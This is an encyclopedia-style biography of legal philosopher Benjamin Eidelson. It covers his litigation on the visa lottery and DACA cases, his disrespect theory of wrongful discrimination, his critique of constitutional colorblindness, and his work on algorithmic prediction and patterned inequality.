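# Benjamin Eidelson: philosopher of discrimination and Harvard Law School professor

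## Training at Yale and Oxford, clerkships and appellate practice, to 2019

Benjamin Eidelson is a legal scholar and philosopher at Harvard University, where he is the Felix Frankfurter Professor of Law and an Affiliate Professor of Philosophy. He is known mainly for a theory that traces the wrong of discrimination to a failure to respect persons. He also writes on constitutional law, the law governing federal agencies and how judges should read statutes. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's center for internet research, lists algorithmic discrimination and the regulation of artificial intelligence among his interests in its profile *Ben Eidelson*. Outside universities, he is probably best known for a legal argument he developed as a lawyer for some of the challengers to the Trump administration's attempt to end a large immigration program. The Supreme Court blocked the attempt on that ground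 in 2020.

### Degrees and clerkships

Eidelson graduated summa cum laude from Yale College in 2008 with a B.A. in philosophy and political science, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. He earned two graduate degrees in philosophy there, a B.Phil. in 2010 and a D.Phil., Oxford's doctorate, in 2011, according to his Harvard Law School faculty page. He also won Oxford's Gilbert Ryle Prize for outstanding achievement in philosophy. His doctoral thesis later became his first book, *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015).

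He then returned to Yale for a law degree, which he finished in 2014. There he was editor-in-chief of the *Yale Law Journal*, a student-run journal in which law professors compete to publish, and a student director of the Supreme Court Advocacy Clinic, where students help prepare cases for the Court. His Justia directory entry lists four paper prizes from those years, including one for the best paper in the philosophy of law and one for the best paper on the Bill of Rights.

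One of his student papers, *The Majoritarian Filibuster* (Eidelson, 2013), appeared in the journal. It examined the filibuster, the Senate practice by which a minority can block a bill unless sixty of the hundred senators vote to end debate. Eidelson answered the usual complaint that this thwarts majority rule by arguing that a narrow Senate majority often represents only a minority of Americans, since every state has two senators whatever its population. He found that in half of the Congresses of the previous two decades, the minorities that filibustered successfully usually represented more people than the majorities they stopped. He suggested keeping the filibuster but lowering the sixty-vote threshold, so that a blocking group would need more senators and be more likely to represent most of the country.

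Eidelson went on to clerk in 2014–15 for Merrick Garland, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit), and in 2016–17 for Justice Elena Kagan at the Supreme Court. Clerks are usually recent law graduates who work for a judge for about a year. They read the parties' briefs, research the law, write memos before argument and help draft opinions. At the Supreme Court, they also sort through the thousands of petitions from which the justices pick the few dozen cases they will hear.

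That leaves a year between them. Justia's directory lists an undated job at the law firm Jenner & Block in that gap, then a second stint there from 2017 to 2019. Harvard's accounts mention only the second stint, so Justia is the only source for the first, though the timing is plausible. Both entries place him in the firm's appellate and Supreme Court practice, whose lawyers write and argue appeals.

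### The visa lottery appeal

The case he argued himself arose from President Trump's "travel ban", a March 2017 executive order that temporarily barred nationals of six majority-Muslim countries from entering the United States. In June the Supreme Court let most of the order take effect, exempting only people with a genuine tie to a person or organization in the country.

Some of those shut out had just won the lottery for "diversity visas," about 50,000 of which the State Department issues each year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Winners who do not have the visa by midnight on September 30 lose their chance. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Almaqrami v. Pompeo* (Griffith, 2019), the State Department sent consular officers instructions two days after the Supreme Court's order. They were to decide first whether a winner qualified for a visa, ignoring the ban,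 and then to refuse the visa anyway if the winner came from a listed country and had no exemption, waiver or qualifying tie. The plaintiffs, from Iran and Yemen, had qualified at the first step but were refused visas at the second.

Civil liberties groups and Jenner & Block filed suit for them in August 2017, according to ACLU-DC's *P.K. v. Tillerson*. They had two arguments. Immigration law forbade officials to decide on these visas by nationality, and the statute on which Trump relied allowed him to suspend *entry*, which is a separate matter from issuing a visa. (A visa only entitles its holder to travel to the border and ask to come in.)

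The refusals are a clear case of direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. It means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or, in this case, nationality. Two winners with identical files could get opposite answers because one of them was Iranian. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using a rule that is neutral on its face but disproportionately excludes members of a group, without adequate justification. For example, a warehouse that hires only people over five foot ten, for work that shorter people do just as well, applies the same rule to everyone but excludes most women.

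On September 29, 2017, a day before the deadline, Judge Tanya Chutkan declined to order the visas but told the government to hold back unused visa numbers for the plaintiffs. The following March she dismissed the case as moot because the executive order had expired, so the district court never decided whether the refusals were lawful.

Eidelson argued the appeal on December 14, 2018. Courthouse News reported that Judge Thomas Griffith pressed him on the Supreme Court's decision earlier that year to uphold a later version of the ban. Eidelson maintained that the decision helped his clients. He also argued that the case could continue as long as the relief they sought would do them some good if granted. On August 13, 2019, the court agreed that the case was not moot. Griffith wrote that whether a judge could still order visas for the plaintiffs after the deadline was part of the merits, and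 that their claim that a judge could was not so implausible as to deprive the court of jurisdiction.

The appeal revived the suit, and in October 2021 the district court called the plaintiffs' reading of the order "well founded" and urged the parties to settle. But the plaintiffs were still waiting for a ruling in May 2022, when the case summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *P.K. v. Tillerson* ends.

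### The ban on transgender military service

Eidelson also worked on a constitutional challenge to Trump's ban on transgender people serving openly in the armed forces. Trump announced the ban on Twitter in July 2017 and signed a formal directive in August, and several groups sued. The Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *Benjamin Eidelson* describes him as co-counsel to plaintiffs but does not name the suit.

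The central claim in this litigation was based on the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws, which the Fourteenth Amendment imposes on the states and courts enforce against the federal government through the Fifth. In its own suit, the ACLU argued that the ban violated this guarantee by singling out transgender people for worse treatment based on speculation and stereotypes. Unequal effects alone would not have been enough, because the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that equal protection forbids direct discrimination but not a neutral rule that merely affects one group more harshly. Claims of indirect discrimination therefore generally depend on statutes.

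Lambda Legal, which took part in the litigation, reports that lower courts blocked the ban, but the Supreme Court let it take effect while the cases continued. The Biden administration rescinded it in 2021.

### The rescission of DACA

DACA, or Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, began in 2012 with a three-page memorandum from Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security. She set out criteria under which many undocumented immigrants who had come to the country as children could receive "deferred action", an official decision to postpone deporting someone. The government had been making such decisions for decades. Under separate, older rules, a person with deferred action could usually also get permission to work and become eligible for Social Security. In *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, Eidelson (2020) explains this structure in detail because his argument depends on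 treating protection from deportation separately from these benefits.

In September 2017 the Trump administration ended DACA on legal grounds. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled against DAPA, a similar program for parents, and the Supreme Court had then split 4–4, which left that ruling in place. Attorney General Jeff Sessions concluded that DACA had the same defects, and Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, rescinded the whole DACA memorandum.

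Eidelson joined the litigation in Washington, D.C., that fall. The challengers included Princeton University, Microsoft and Maria Perales Sanchez, a Princeton graduate (Princeton University, *Princeton, Microsoft, Maria Perales Sanchez ’18 welcome Supreme Court ruling*, 2020). They won in the lower courts. On June 28, 2019, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the D.C. litigation along with two other challenges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Eidelson was days away from starting at Harvard, but he agreed to stay on in a personal capacity and co-write the Supreme Court brief.

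Until then, the challengers had mostly argued that DACA was lawful, and that officials had therefore made a legal error by ending it as unlawful. That argument could win only if five justices thought all parts of DACA were lawful. There was reason to doubt that they would. In *Supreme Court’s DACA Case Pits Legality Against Morality* (Bloomberg Opinion, 2019), Harvard law professor Noah Feldman thought it highly likely that Chief Justice John Roberts had voted against the parents' program. Eidelson told Harvard Law Today, in *Supreme Court adopts Harvard professor’s reasoning in milestone DACA decision*, that he went back into the case looking for the path with the best chance of a majority and saw one he had missed.

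The new argument starts from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" agency decisions. An agency can violate the Act by failing to consider an important aspect of the problem. The argument assumes that everything the Fifth Circuit said was correct. That court had condemned the large-scale grant of work permits and other benefits, but had expressly left alone the Secretary's power to refrain from deporting people. Its reasoning therefore supported cutting off the benefits but not ending the protection from deportation, and nobody in the administration had seriously considered keeping the protection without the benefits.

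More generally, Eidelson argues that when eliminating something valuable would also eliminate a problem, the problem does not by itself explain why anyone should eliminate the valuable thing. He finds the same principle in *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision. An agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because of doubts about the belts, and the Court faulted it for never considering a rule that required airbags alone.

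He made the argument in a *New York Times* op-ed in October 2019, presenting it as an "easy out" that would spare the Court the harder question of DACA's legality. Feldman called it "creative lawyering" and a technicality aimed at Roberts. He also noted that it might save only the part of DACA that let people stay in the country, leaving them unable to work there legally.

On June 18, 2020, the Court ruled 5–4 that the rescission was arbitrary and capricious. Roberts wrote the opinion, which Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan joined in full and Justice Sotomayor joined in most part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. Roberts reasoned that even if the benefits were illegal, "that conclusion supported only disallowing benefits", and that the failure to see this was enough by itself to invalidate the decision. He also faulted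 Duke for not addressing the people who had built their lives around the program, and he refused to consider policy reasons that her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, gave in 2018, after the decision. A separate equal protection claim failed; of the five justices in the majority, only Sotomayor would have let it proceed.

Josh Blackman, a law professor critical of the ruling, accused Roberts of inventing this approach in his chambers. Eidelson replied that he saw no material difference between it and the brief for the D.C. challengers. Eidelson has an interest in being credited with the theory, and so does his employer, whose news service credits him with it. But Feldman had described the argument as Eidelson's in 2019, well before the ruling, which is fairly good evidence that it was his, though it doesn't establish that Roberts took it from the brief.

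The dissenters thought the result perverse. Justice Thomas objected that the majority was forcing agencies to keep running unlawful programs they had inherited, and Justice Alito that the Court had kept DACA in place for an entire presidential term without ever holding that it could not be rescinded. The Center for Immigration Studies' *(Chief Justice) Roberts' Rules of Reliance* quotes both objections with approval. Eidelson answers Thomas that the administration had never claimed that refraining from deportation was itself illegal. By its own account, it had to choose among ways of curing a legal problem, so the harm each would do was obviously relevant, including harm to the 200,000 US-citizen children of DACA recipients. This seems right as a response to the government's stated reasons, and courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. But it is a weaker answer to Thomas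 himself, who believed the whole program had been unlawful from the start.

The ruling did not make DACA permanent, since the administration could try again to end it, giving better reasons. Eidelson defended the decision in a 2021 article, in which he disclosed that he had been co-counsel.

### Appointment at Harvard

He had been a professor for almost a year when the Court ruled. Harvard Law School had appointed him assistant professor from July 1, 2019, six weeks before the D.C. Circuit revived the visa suit. When he arrived, he was already studying how courts cope with, or avoid, having to draw arbitrary lines on questions of degree. He was also using his philosophical work to criticize the Supreme Court's understanding of what it means, in equal protection law, to "treat people as individuals".

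## What makes discrimination wrong: the 2015 book and the 2020 article on colorblindness

Eidelson had already published the theory behind that criticism in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), where he tried to explain what makes an act discrimination and what makes discrimination wrong when it is wrong. He thought it "something of a philosophical embarrassment" that philosophers had done so little on the subject.

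### A neutral definition

Eidelson defines discrimination as differential treatment that occurs because whoever is responsible ascribes some property to one person and not to another. A man discriminates against a woman if he treats her worse than he treats (or would treat) other people because of a difference he perceives between her and them. He may be mistaken about the difference, and it need not be his main reason. An employer who fires a woman because he expects women of her age to take maternity leave has discriminated by sex, even if what he cares about is keeping the office fully staffed.

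The word "perceives" matters because discrimination depends on the trait the discriminator ascribes to someone, not on every trait that helped cause the bad treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* (2026) retells an example of Eidelson's that shows this. A landlord who dislikes a certain religion turns away an applicant who belongs to it. The religious lessons her parents gave her also helped cause the refusal, because without them she would not have had the faith, but nobody would say that the landlord discriminated against her because of those lessons.

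The definition is morally neutral. A theater that auditions only children for a child's part discriminates by age but does nothing wrong. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish political philosopher and one of Eidelson's main critics, prefers a narrower definition, which he cites in his review of the book (Lippert-Rasmussen (2017), *Benjamin Eidelson, Discrimination and Disrespect*). He limits the kind of discrimination that interests him to "socially salient" groups, those whose defining trait shapes how people deal with one another across many parts of life, such as race and religion but not eye color. This fits ordinary speech better, since few people would call refusing to serve Scorpios discrimination. Eidelson answers that people who narrow the definition until it covers only acts that seem wrong bring in moral judgments without defending them. He can still say, when he turns to what makes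 discrimination wrong, that discrimination by race is usually far worse than discrimination by star sign.

The definition has an awkward result for indirect discrimination. If the manager of the warehouse that hires only people over five foot ten chose the height rule to keep women out, a perception about sex explains what he does, and he is discriminating directly even though the rule is neutral. If he never thought about sex, he discriminates against short people but not, in Eidelson's sense, against women. Eidelson concludes that some indirect discrimination is really direct discrimination, and that the rest, although morally and legally suspect, may not be best described as discrimination.

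He has two arguments for this. If unequal effects were enough, a state would be discriminating whenever it failed to raise spending on middle schools, since the loss would fall hardest on children who are already disadvantaged. Stretching the word this far also obscures what most people regard as the central case, mistreatment out of hostility. On his view, the law could still forbid the warehouse rule. Eidelson thinks legislators can have good reason to make employers, who control access to jobs, carry some of the burden of reducing inequality. He also considers a rationale that goes back to Jeremy Bentham, on which lawmakers forbid conduct because it tends to indicate another wrong that is hard to prove, in this case a hidden preference for men.

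Sophia Moreau, a philosopher of law in Toronto, objects that even the manager who never considered anyone's sex wrongs women, because he has negligently given their interests too little weight. The objection has some force against Eidelson, who thinks that giving people's interests too little weight can be a form of disrespect. Eidelson could accept that the manager disrespected women but deny that the manager discriminated against them, though much of the disagreement would then be about labels.

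### Disrespect for equality and autonomy

Eidelson argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for someone as a person. Respecting someone in this sense means giving proper weight to the fact that they are a person when deciding what to do, and has nothing to do with admiring them. Earlier versions of the theory based disrespect on a belief that the victim had lower moral worth. Frej Klem Thomsen rejects the whole approach but thinks Eidelson's version is stronger (Thomsen (2023), *No Disrespect*), because people often mistreat others whom they sincerely believe to be their equals.

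For Eidelson, respecting people means recognizing both their equality and their autonomy. Equality means that a person's interests count as much as anyone else's, unless there is a good reason to discount them. Autonomy is people's capacity to shape their own lives. To respect it, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of the choices by which she has made herself who she is, and must allow, when predicting what she will do, that she may decide otherwise. These requirements apply well beyond race, as Eidelson explains in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020). An employer who rejects a man for an old conviction, despite obvious evidence that he has turned his life around, also fails to take seriously his efforts to define himself.

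Suppose the landlord's applicant is a Sikh with a steady job and ten years of good references, and he turns her away because he dislikes Sikhs. He has ascribed a religion to her and treated her worse for it, so he has discriminated. He has also failed to respect her as an equal, because he has given her interest in having a home less weight than other people's on account of her religion, which gives him no reason to discount it. If he instead has nothing against Sikhs but believes that they pay late, and so never opens her references, he ignores what she has done with her life and fails to respect her autonomy. Noticing her religion is not the problem, since it may itself be one of her self-defining choices. In both cases he wrongs her even if she finds a better apartment the next day and never learns why he refused.

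Discrimination can be wrong because of its effects even when it shows no obvious disrespect. Eidelson calls such discrimination contingently wrongful. Monks might rent their spare rooms only to people of their own faith, so that the lodgers can join in daily prayers. They have considered outsiders' interests fairly and know that there are plenty of rooms nearby, so their policy shows no obvious disrespect. It could still be wrong if most landlords in town did the same and outsiders had nowhere to live, but it would stop being wrong once enough other housing appeared.

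### Why racial profiling is only contingently wrong

Eidelson puts racial profiling in this category, in the case study that ends the book. Profiling need not be a failure to treat people as individuals, though it can at first look like one. Customs officers might search members of one ethnic group more often because sound records show that a smuggling ring recruits mainly from it. If they give the records no more weight than they deserve, and also look at how each traveler behaves, they are not ignoring anyone's choices. They also need not count the group members' interests for less, provided they would search anyone else whom the evidence made equally suspicious.

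Eidelson opposes profiling for a different reason. He argues that police should not draw inferences from race to crime, even when the statistics are good and the officers feel no contempt, because such inferences have gone together with contempt for so long that they are still likely to cause "deep hurt".

Much real profiling is worse than this, and Eidelson says that profiling that stems from contempt is disrespectful in itself. The line between profiling that is disrespectful in itself and profiling that is not is also blurrier than the book's layout suggests. In the 2020 article he points out that anyone who respects a person will count the predictable hurt an action would cause her as a reason against it. Police chiefs who know what their stops do to people and give it no weight therefore disrespect them, however good the statistics are. It is still contingent that the stops have this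 meaning in the first place.

### Rival accounts and objections

The main rival theory bases the wrong on harm. Deborah Hellman, an American legal scholar, called Lippert-Rasmussen's defense of it "provocative" in her review of his 2013 book (Hellman (2014), *Born Free and Equal?*). On his view, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already undeservedly badly off. Small acts by many people add up. The theory explains why it seems worse to exclude a member of a despised minority than a member of a dominant group. It has more trouble explaining why it is wrong to discriminate against the Sikh applicant who ends up in a better apartment. Defenders of the theory can say that her case reveals only the landlord's bad character, or that he broke a rule that does the most good when everyone always follows it. Neither answer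 quite captures her complaint, which would be about what he did to her. Eidelson accepts that harm can also make discrimination wrong, so the dispute is over whether disrespect adds anything.

Other philosophers, including Moreau, start from social inequality. Moreau holds that discrimination fails to treat people as equals in several ways. It can keep a group in a subordinate position, deny people goods they need to take part in society as equals, or force them to treat a trait such as their religion as a drawback in every decision they make. Her account fits much of what victims report. But one can ask why subordination is wrong, and the natural answers, that it harms people or denies their equal standing, lead back to the older theories.

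Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when its social meaning demeans people. Eidelson replies that breaking a convention has no moral importance by itself. If a tourist innocently utters a slur in a language he barely knows and nobody is worse off for it, it is hard to say what he has done wrong.

Lippert-Rasmussen's review called Eidelson's book "absolutely terrific", according to the bookseller Booktopia. The review cites his own 2006 article, in which he raised a difficulty for disrespect theories. Suppose that animals and humans have equal moral status. One scientist performs painful experiments on animals while falsely believing that they matter less than people, and another performs the same experiments while correctly believing that they matter equally. If disrespect consists in a false belief about the victim's status, the first scientist should be acting worse than the second,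 but intuitively he is not.

Eidelson's answer is that both scientists show disrespect because they fail to give the animals' interests equal weight. The one who knows better may be worse, because he acts in defiance of what he knows, which Eidelson calls contempt. A note in the review suggests that when Eidelson explains contempt, he may be using "realize" to apply only to truths (nobody can realize that the earth is flat). If so, a man who wrongly thought some creature his equal and abused it anyway could not feel contempt for it, though his state of mind would be just like that of the scientist who knows better. Eidelson could reply that the man's character is equally bad, but that the creature he defied was not really his equal. This looks like a detail of the definition that doesn't affect the main answer. Thomsen, however, thinks a version of the original objection still works against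 Eidelson.

In his 2013 book Lippert-Rasmussen also suspected that respect is "parasitic on a prior account" of what morality requires. To know whether the landlord disrespected the applicant, one must already know which reasons he should have weighed, and those reasons then seem to explain the wrong without any appeal to respect. The best reply is that ignoring a reason is a separate fault from causing the harm the reason is about. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has still given the children too little thought. Even so, Eidelson must still explain when there is "good reason" to discount someone's interests. People rightly favor their own children and friends, and he must also say why the landlord may not favor his fellow believers in the same way.

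Many philosophers doubt that motives can make an act wrong. Someone who saves a drowning man in hope of a reward still acts permissibly. By the same reasoning, the landlord's dislike of Sikhs would show only that he is a bad person. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known recent defender of this view, makes an exception for discrimination, and so does Eidelson. A landlord may turn down an applicant for many reasons, so only his actual reason can explain why this refusal is wrong.

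Thomsen also makes the reverse objection, using people who do the right thing for disrespectful reasons. Suppose the landlord despises Sikhs but rents to the applicant to annoy his neighbors. Surely he should not have refused her. Eidelson can answer that his theory is about people whom discrimination disfavors, and she got the apartment. That answer works, but it means that disrespect makes discrimination wrong only when combined with some disadvantage, which brings the theory somewhat closer to its rival.

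Philosophers still disagree about the disrespect account. Thomsen wants to abandon it. Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak argued in 2025 for a revised version, on which bad attitudes make discrimination against marginalized groups wrong because they are part of what keeps those groups in an unjustly low position. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025), finds that harm, disrespect and social inequality each explain some standard cases, but explain indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithms less well. He calls the prospects of any single explanation "bleak". Eidelson never claimed that disrespect was the only thing that makes discrimination wrong, so this conclusion counts less against him than it might seem to.

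### The argument against colorblindness

In the 2020 article, Eidelson applies his account of autonomy to American constitutional law. "Colorblindness" is the view that government may almost never take account of race, even to integrate schools or admit more minority students. Its critics usually object that the conservative justices care too much about individuals and too little about groups. Eidelson starts from the justices' focus on individuals and examines what follows from it.

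Their case has force. They hold that the Constitution contains a "simple command" to treat citizens as individuals, not simply as parts of a racial class. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), which struck down a rule that let only people of Hawaiian ancestry vote for certain trustees, Justice Kennedy wrote that judging people by their ancestry instead of their own merit "demeans the dignity and worth of a person". The Court has used the same idea to stop prosecutors from removing Black jurors based on guesses about their sympathies. In *Parents Involved* (2007), it rejected two school districts' use of race in assigning pupils, and Kennedy objected to reducing a child to an official racial label. On this view, the government wrongs each person it classifies, even when its intentions are good, and arguments that racial policies are divisive cannot explain that wrong.

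Eidelson replies that "treating people as individuals" can mean two things. One is simply deciding case by case. The soccer manager Harry Redknapp earned praise for doing this with his players' training, and a city does it with dogs if it tests each one instead of banning whole breeds. The other is respecting someone as a person with a life of her own, which is what a patient wants when she complains that her doctor sees only her weight. The justices need this richer meaning, because governments generalize about people all the time and nobody thinks every generalization is demeaning.

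Eidelson argues that people's individuality matters because they are autonomous. Judging someone without regard to her choices is like judging a painting without regard to anything the painter did. So respect requires decision-makers to consider evidence of those choices, but not to ignore other relevant facts, including race. The "simple command" seems to rule out considering race only because of the word "simply". A university can consider both an applicant's race and what she has made of herself, just as a passenger can use a bus driver to get to work without treating him as a mere tool.

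Eidelson argues that ignoring race can make it harder to treat people as individuals. Suppose an admissions committee takes a student's close ties with professors as a sign of intellectual drive. In a field experiment by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, professors were more likely to respond to white men who sought such ties. A committee that ignores this will overrate white men's drive and underrate everyone else's. Eidelson applies the point to the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, which the university lost at the Supreme Court in 2023. Harvard blamed Asian American applicants' lower "personal" ratings largely on others, such as high-school counselors who may have written them weaker letters. If that was true, he argues, Harvard may have wronged those applicants by failing to count their ethnicity in their favor.

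This is a good answer to the claim that racial inferences are always demeaning. Shin (2016) had reached a related conclusion, that the legal rules requiring individual treatment do not mandate "group-blindness", but he thanks Eidelson for comments, so the two are not wholly independent. The correction for bias is harder to assess because it relies on averages. An applicant whose counselor was fair would get the same adjustment as one whose counselor was not. Eidelson can reply that anyone who reads a recommendation relies on generalizations about recommenders, and that uncorrected letters mislead more. That may be right about accuracy, but it might not satisfy an applicant who wanted the committee to consider her as an individual. Eidelson concedes that such corrections could make race more prominent, or leave beneficiaries feeling that they owe their success to their race.

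School integration raises a different problem, because the districts in *Parents Involved* were not using race mainly to infer anything about a child's character. Eidelson says he sees no argument that sorting by race is disrespectful in itself. A defender of colorblindness could answer that respecting individuals also means not letting an unchosen trait decide what they get. But school districts routinely assign children by home address, which children do not choose either, and few people find that demeaning. The defender therefore has to explain why race is different, and the obvious explanation is its history.

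Eidelson accepts that centuries of abuse may have made almost any official use of race look like contempt, and therefore hurtful. In that case, he argues, the justices should enforce colorblindness with regret, because the convention makes otherwise harmless and useful policies wrong. They should also stop comparing help for minority broadcasters to apartheid, as Kennedy once did, since such language strengthens the meaning that causes the hurt. Where a policy's meaning is still uncertain, they could try to change it by explaining why nobody need take offense, much as a man can check his phone in a meeting without insulting anyone if he first says he is expecting an urgent message. Eidelson admits that this often fails. In 1896 the Court denied that segregation marked Black people as inferior, but the denial did not change what segregation meant.

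The strongest practical case for a strict rule is that officials and citizens may be unable to tell respectful uses of race from disrespectful ones. Eidelson suggests a narrower convention against inferences that match traditional racial stereotypes, which would rule out the most likely abuses but still allow integration. He also discusses Black students at the University of Minnesota who objected to campus crime alerts that kept describing suspects as Black. Such descriptions need not involve any inference from race to criminality, but many people find them insulting. Eidelson argues that if judges protect white parents from a school placement that offends them, they cannot consistently dismiss those students' objection as a misunderstanding.

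## Predictive algorithms and unequal outcomes: the 2021 article and the dispute with Deborah Hellman

A predictive algorithm is a formal procedure that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, reoffend or do a job well. Unlike the crime alerts at Minnesota, which mentioned race openly, it can leave race out and still rate Black people as worse risks on average. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) asks why that should trouble anyone if the estimates are accurate. The article grew out of his November 2020 keynote for a workshop on algorithmic fairness at the University of Copenhagen. Lippert-Rasmussen was one of the two people who invited him.

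Much of the public argument about such tools concerns their mistakes. The usual example is COMPAS, a program that several American states use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. As the philosopher Renée Jorgensen notes in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), COMPAS is equally likely to misclassify defendants of any race, but it tends to overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants and underestimate the risk posed by white defendants.

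Some of the gap comes from bad data. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same offense, a model trained on arrests will overstate how often Black people offend. Eidelson accepts this but asks what would be wrong with the gap that remained if the data were fixed. Some gap would remain, he argues, because people who have had worse opportunities will on average do worse at things like paying back loans. If they did just as well, their supposed disadvantages would not be disadvantages. The lopsided errors have the same source. In a group where more people default, a larger share of those who would have repaid also have the low savings or gaps in their work history that often precede a default, so an algorithm wrongly marks down more of them.

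### Why accurate selection can still do harm

Eidelson answers that patterned inequality does grave damage and that accurate selection reproduces it. By patterned inequality he means inequality in resources, opportunity and status that follows the lines of socially important identities such as race and gender. If two countries had the same spread of incomes, but the poor were a cross-section of the population in one and mostly Black in the other, Eidelson thinks the second country would have more misery and less equality of opportunity.

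Self-confirming stereotypes are part of the reason. Employers can see race more easily than skill, so they have reason to use race as a clue once the two are correlated. Young people in the disfavored group learn to expect this and have less reason to spend years on training, which makes the clue more reliable. Isolation adds to the disadvantage. Black Americans' neighborhoods and social networks are largely separate from white Americans', so when one person loses a job, her neighbors also lose a contact who might have helped them find work. Stigma then affects how everyone else responds to a group's problems, and Eidelson contrasts the reaction to crack cocaine in Black communities with the reaction to opioids in white ones. Women do not live apart from men, but he thinks stereotypes help keep women in lower-status jobs in much the same way.

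Eidelson takes these mechanisms from other scholars, chiefly the economist Glenn Loury, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos, and offers no new evidence for them. He avoids the more familiar word "subordination" because it suggests that somebody did the subordinating. Centuries of racial oppression produced the American pattern, but he thinks the case for breaking it up would be just as strong if no one had done wrong to produce it.

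To illustrate the premise about selection with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Because of unequal schooling, 25 percent of A's applicants would do the job well, but only 15 percent of B's. The employer's test passes 80 percent of A's good performers, 60 percent of B's, and no one who would do badly.

| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
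|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Would perform well | 200 | 30 | 13% |
| Pass the test | 160 | 18 | 10% |

An all-knowing employer would skip the test and hire the 230 people who would do well. It would misjudge no one, yet B's share would fall from 20 to 13 percent. Eidelson's objection applies to this employer too, so he concludes that the problem is not really about algorithms, or even about prediction. He is not sceptical about merit either, by which he means only whatever attributes serve the purpose of the selection.

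Real tests reduce B's share further, because B's good performers tend to be less typical of good performers as a whole. One of them may have gone to a two-year college and changed jobs often, like many people who would do the work badly, so an employer looking for applicants who are likely to do well will pass her over. In the example, the test misses one in five of A's good performers and two in five of B's.

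Eidelson's argument depends on consequences, which he illustrates with a hypothetical bank whose cautious mortgage criteria exclude nearly all Black applicants. Looser criteria would let more of them borrow, but many of the new borrowers would default and lose their homes, leaving them worse off than if the bank had refused them. That might well set back the effort to reduce patterned inequality. If so, his argument would favor the cautious criteria, despite the wider racial gap in lending.

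He thinks the same concern provides much of the justification for discrimination law. Bans on direct discrimination, bans on indirect discrimination and voluntary affirmative action can all bring more members of disadvantaged groups into good positions. This explains why the law forbids employers to use race as a clue even when it is statistically sound. Eidelson accepts that, on this view, some people get legal rights because helping them improves the pattern, while others who are just as badly off get none. He still believes that disrespect wrongs individuals, as he argued in 2015, but he treats that as a separate matter. He also acknowledges that some Supreme Court justices, perhaps a majority, would resist a deliberate effort to change racial patterns.

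The argument is more persuasive as a case for a law than as a complaint against one firm. The employer in the example would need only five more people from B to raise B's share of its 178 hires to 13 percent. That would hardly change a national pattern, but a rule that bound every employer might change it.

### Hellman's theory of compounding injustice

Hellman thinks the rejected applicant can have a complaint of her own. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. It can make the data inaccurate, as when sexist managers give women worse reviews than their work deserves. It can also leave people with fewer skills, less money or poorer health, which the data then record accurately. She expects the errors to shrink as data collection improves, so she concentrates on the accurate data.

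On Hellman's view, someone compounds an injustice when he makes the harm of an earlier wrong worse and takes that wrong, or its effects, as a reason for what he does. Her main case is a life insurer that charges a woman called Amy more because her partner abused her. The price may be actuarially correct, since abused women are more likely to die during the policy. But the abuse now costs Amy money as well, and the insurer has used it to set her price. In another of Hellman's cases, which Eidelson discusses at length, a state wants to give early release to prisoners who are unlikely to reoffend, and a history of childhood abuse predicts reoffending. Hellman thinks the state has a strong reason to leave that history out of its model.

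Under the condition about reasons, a person can add to the harm of an injustice without compounding the injustice in Hellman's sense. Someone who opens a shop near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery adds to the harm the robbery did, but she compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's trouble is part of her reason for opening now.

Few decision-makers use a person's victimhood as openly as Amy's insurer, and Hellman wants to cover more ordinary decisions. Aliyah attended a school that lacked resources because funds were distributed unjustly, and an employer rejects her because she lacks skills. The employer has no interest in which school she attended. Hellman holds that the employer still compounds the injustice, because it chooses its criteria against a background of unjust schooling. Machine learning may not avoid this problem. Darnell earns little because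 employers have discriminated against him, so a lender stops using income and looks for other predictors. It may settle on credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have affected all of these too.

Hellman thinks employers and lenders have a reason to avoid decisions that would compound an injustice, but other reasons can outweigh it. She allows that it may help only applicants who fall just short. A lender needs only good grounds to suspect that injustice led to an applicant's low income, not proof, though the reason is weaker when the link is less likely. For life insurance she thinks a law may be necessary, because a company that ignored abuse while its competitors considered it would lose customers.

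Her theory does not cover every case of indirect discrimination. The warehouse's height rule excludes most women, but their being shorter is not the result of a wrong done to them. Eidelson makes this point about a real height rule for prison guards, which the Supreme Court considered in 1977, and adds that Hellman acknowledges the limit. His own argument covers such rules because they keep women out of traditionally male jobs.

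### Eidelson's reply

Eidelson agrees that something about Hellman's cases is disturbing but thinks other considerations explain it. One is prioritarian regard, his term for the moral reason not to make things worse for people who are already undeservedly worse off. This reason applies to Amy, but it also applies to a woman whom nobody wronged and whose prospects are equally poor because of an inherited disease. The insurer's reasons make no difference here either, since what counts is how badly off its customers already are.

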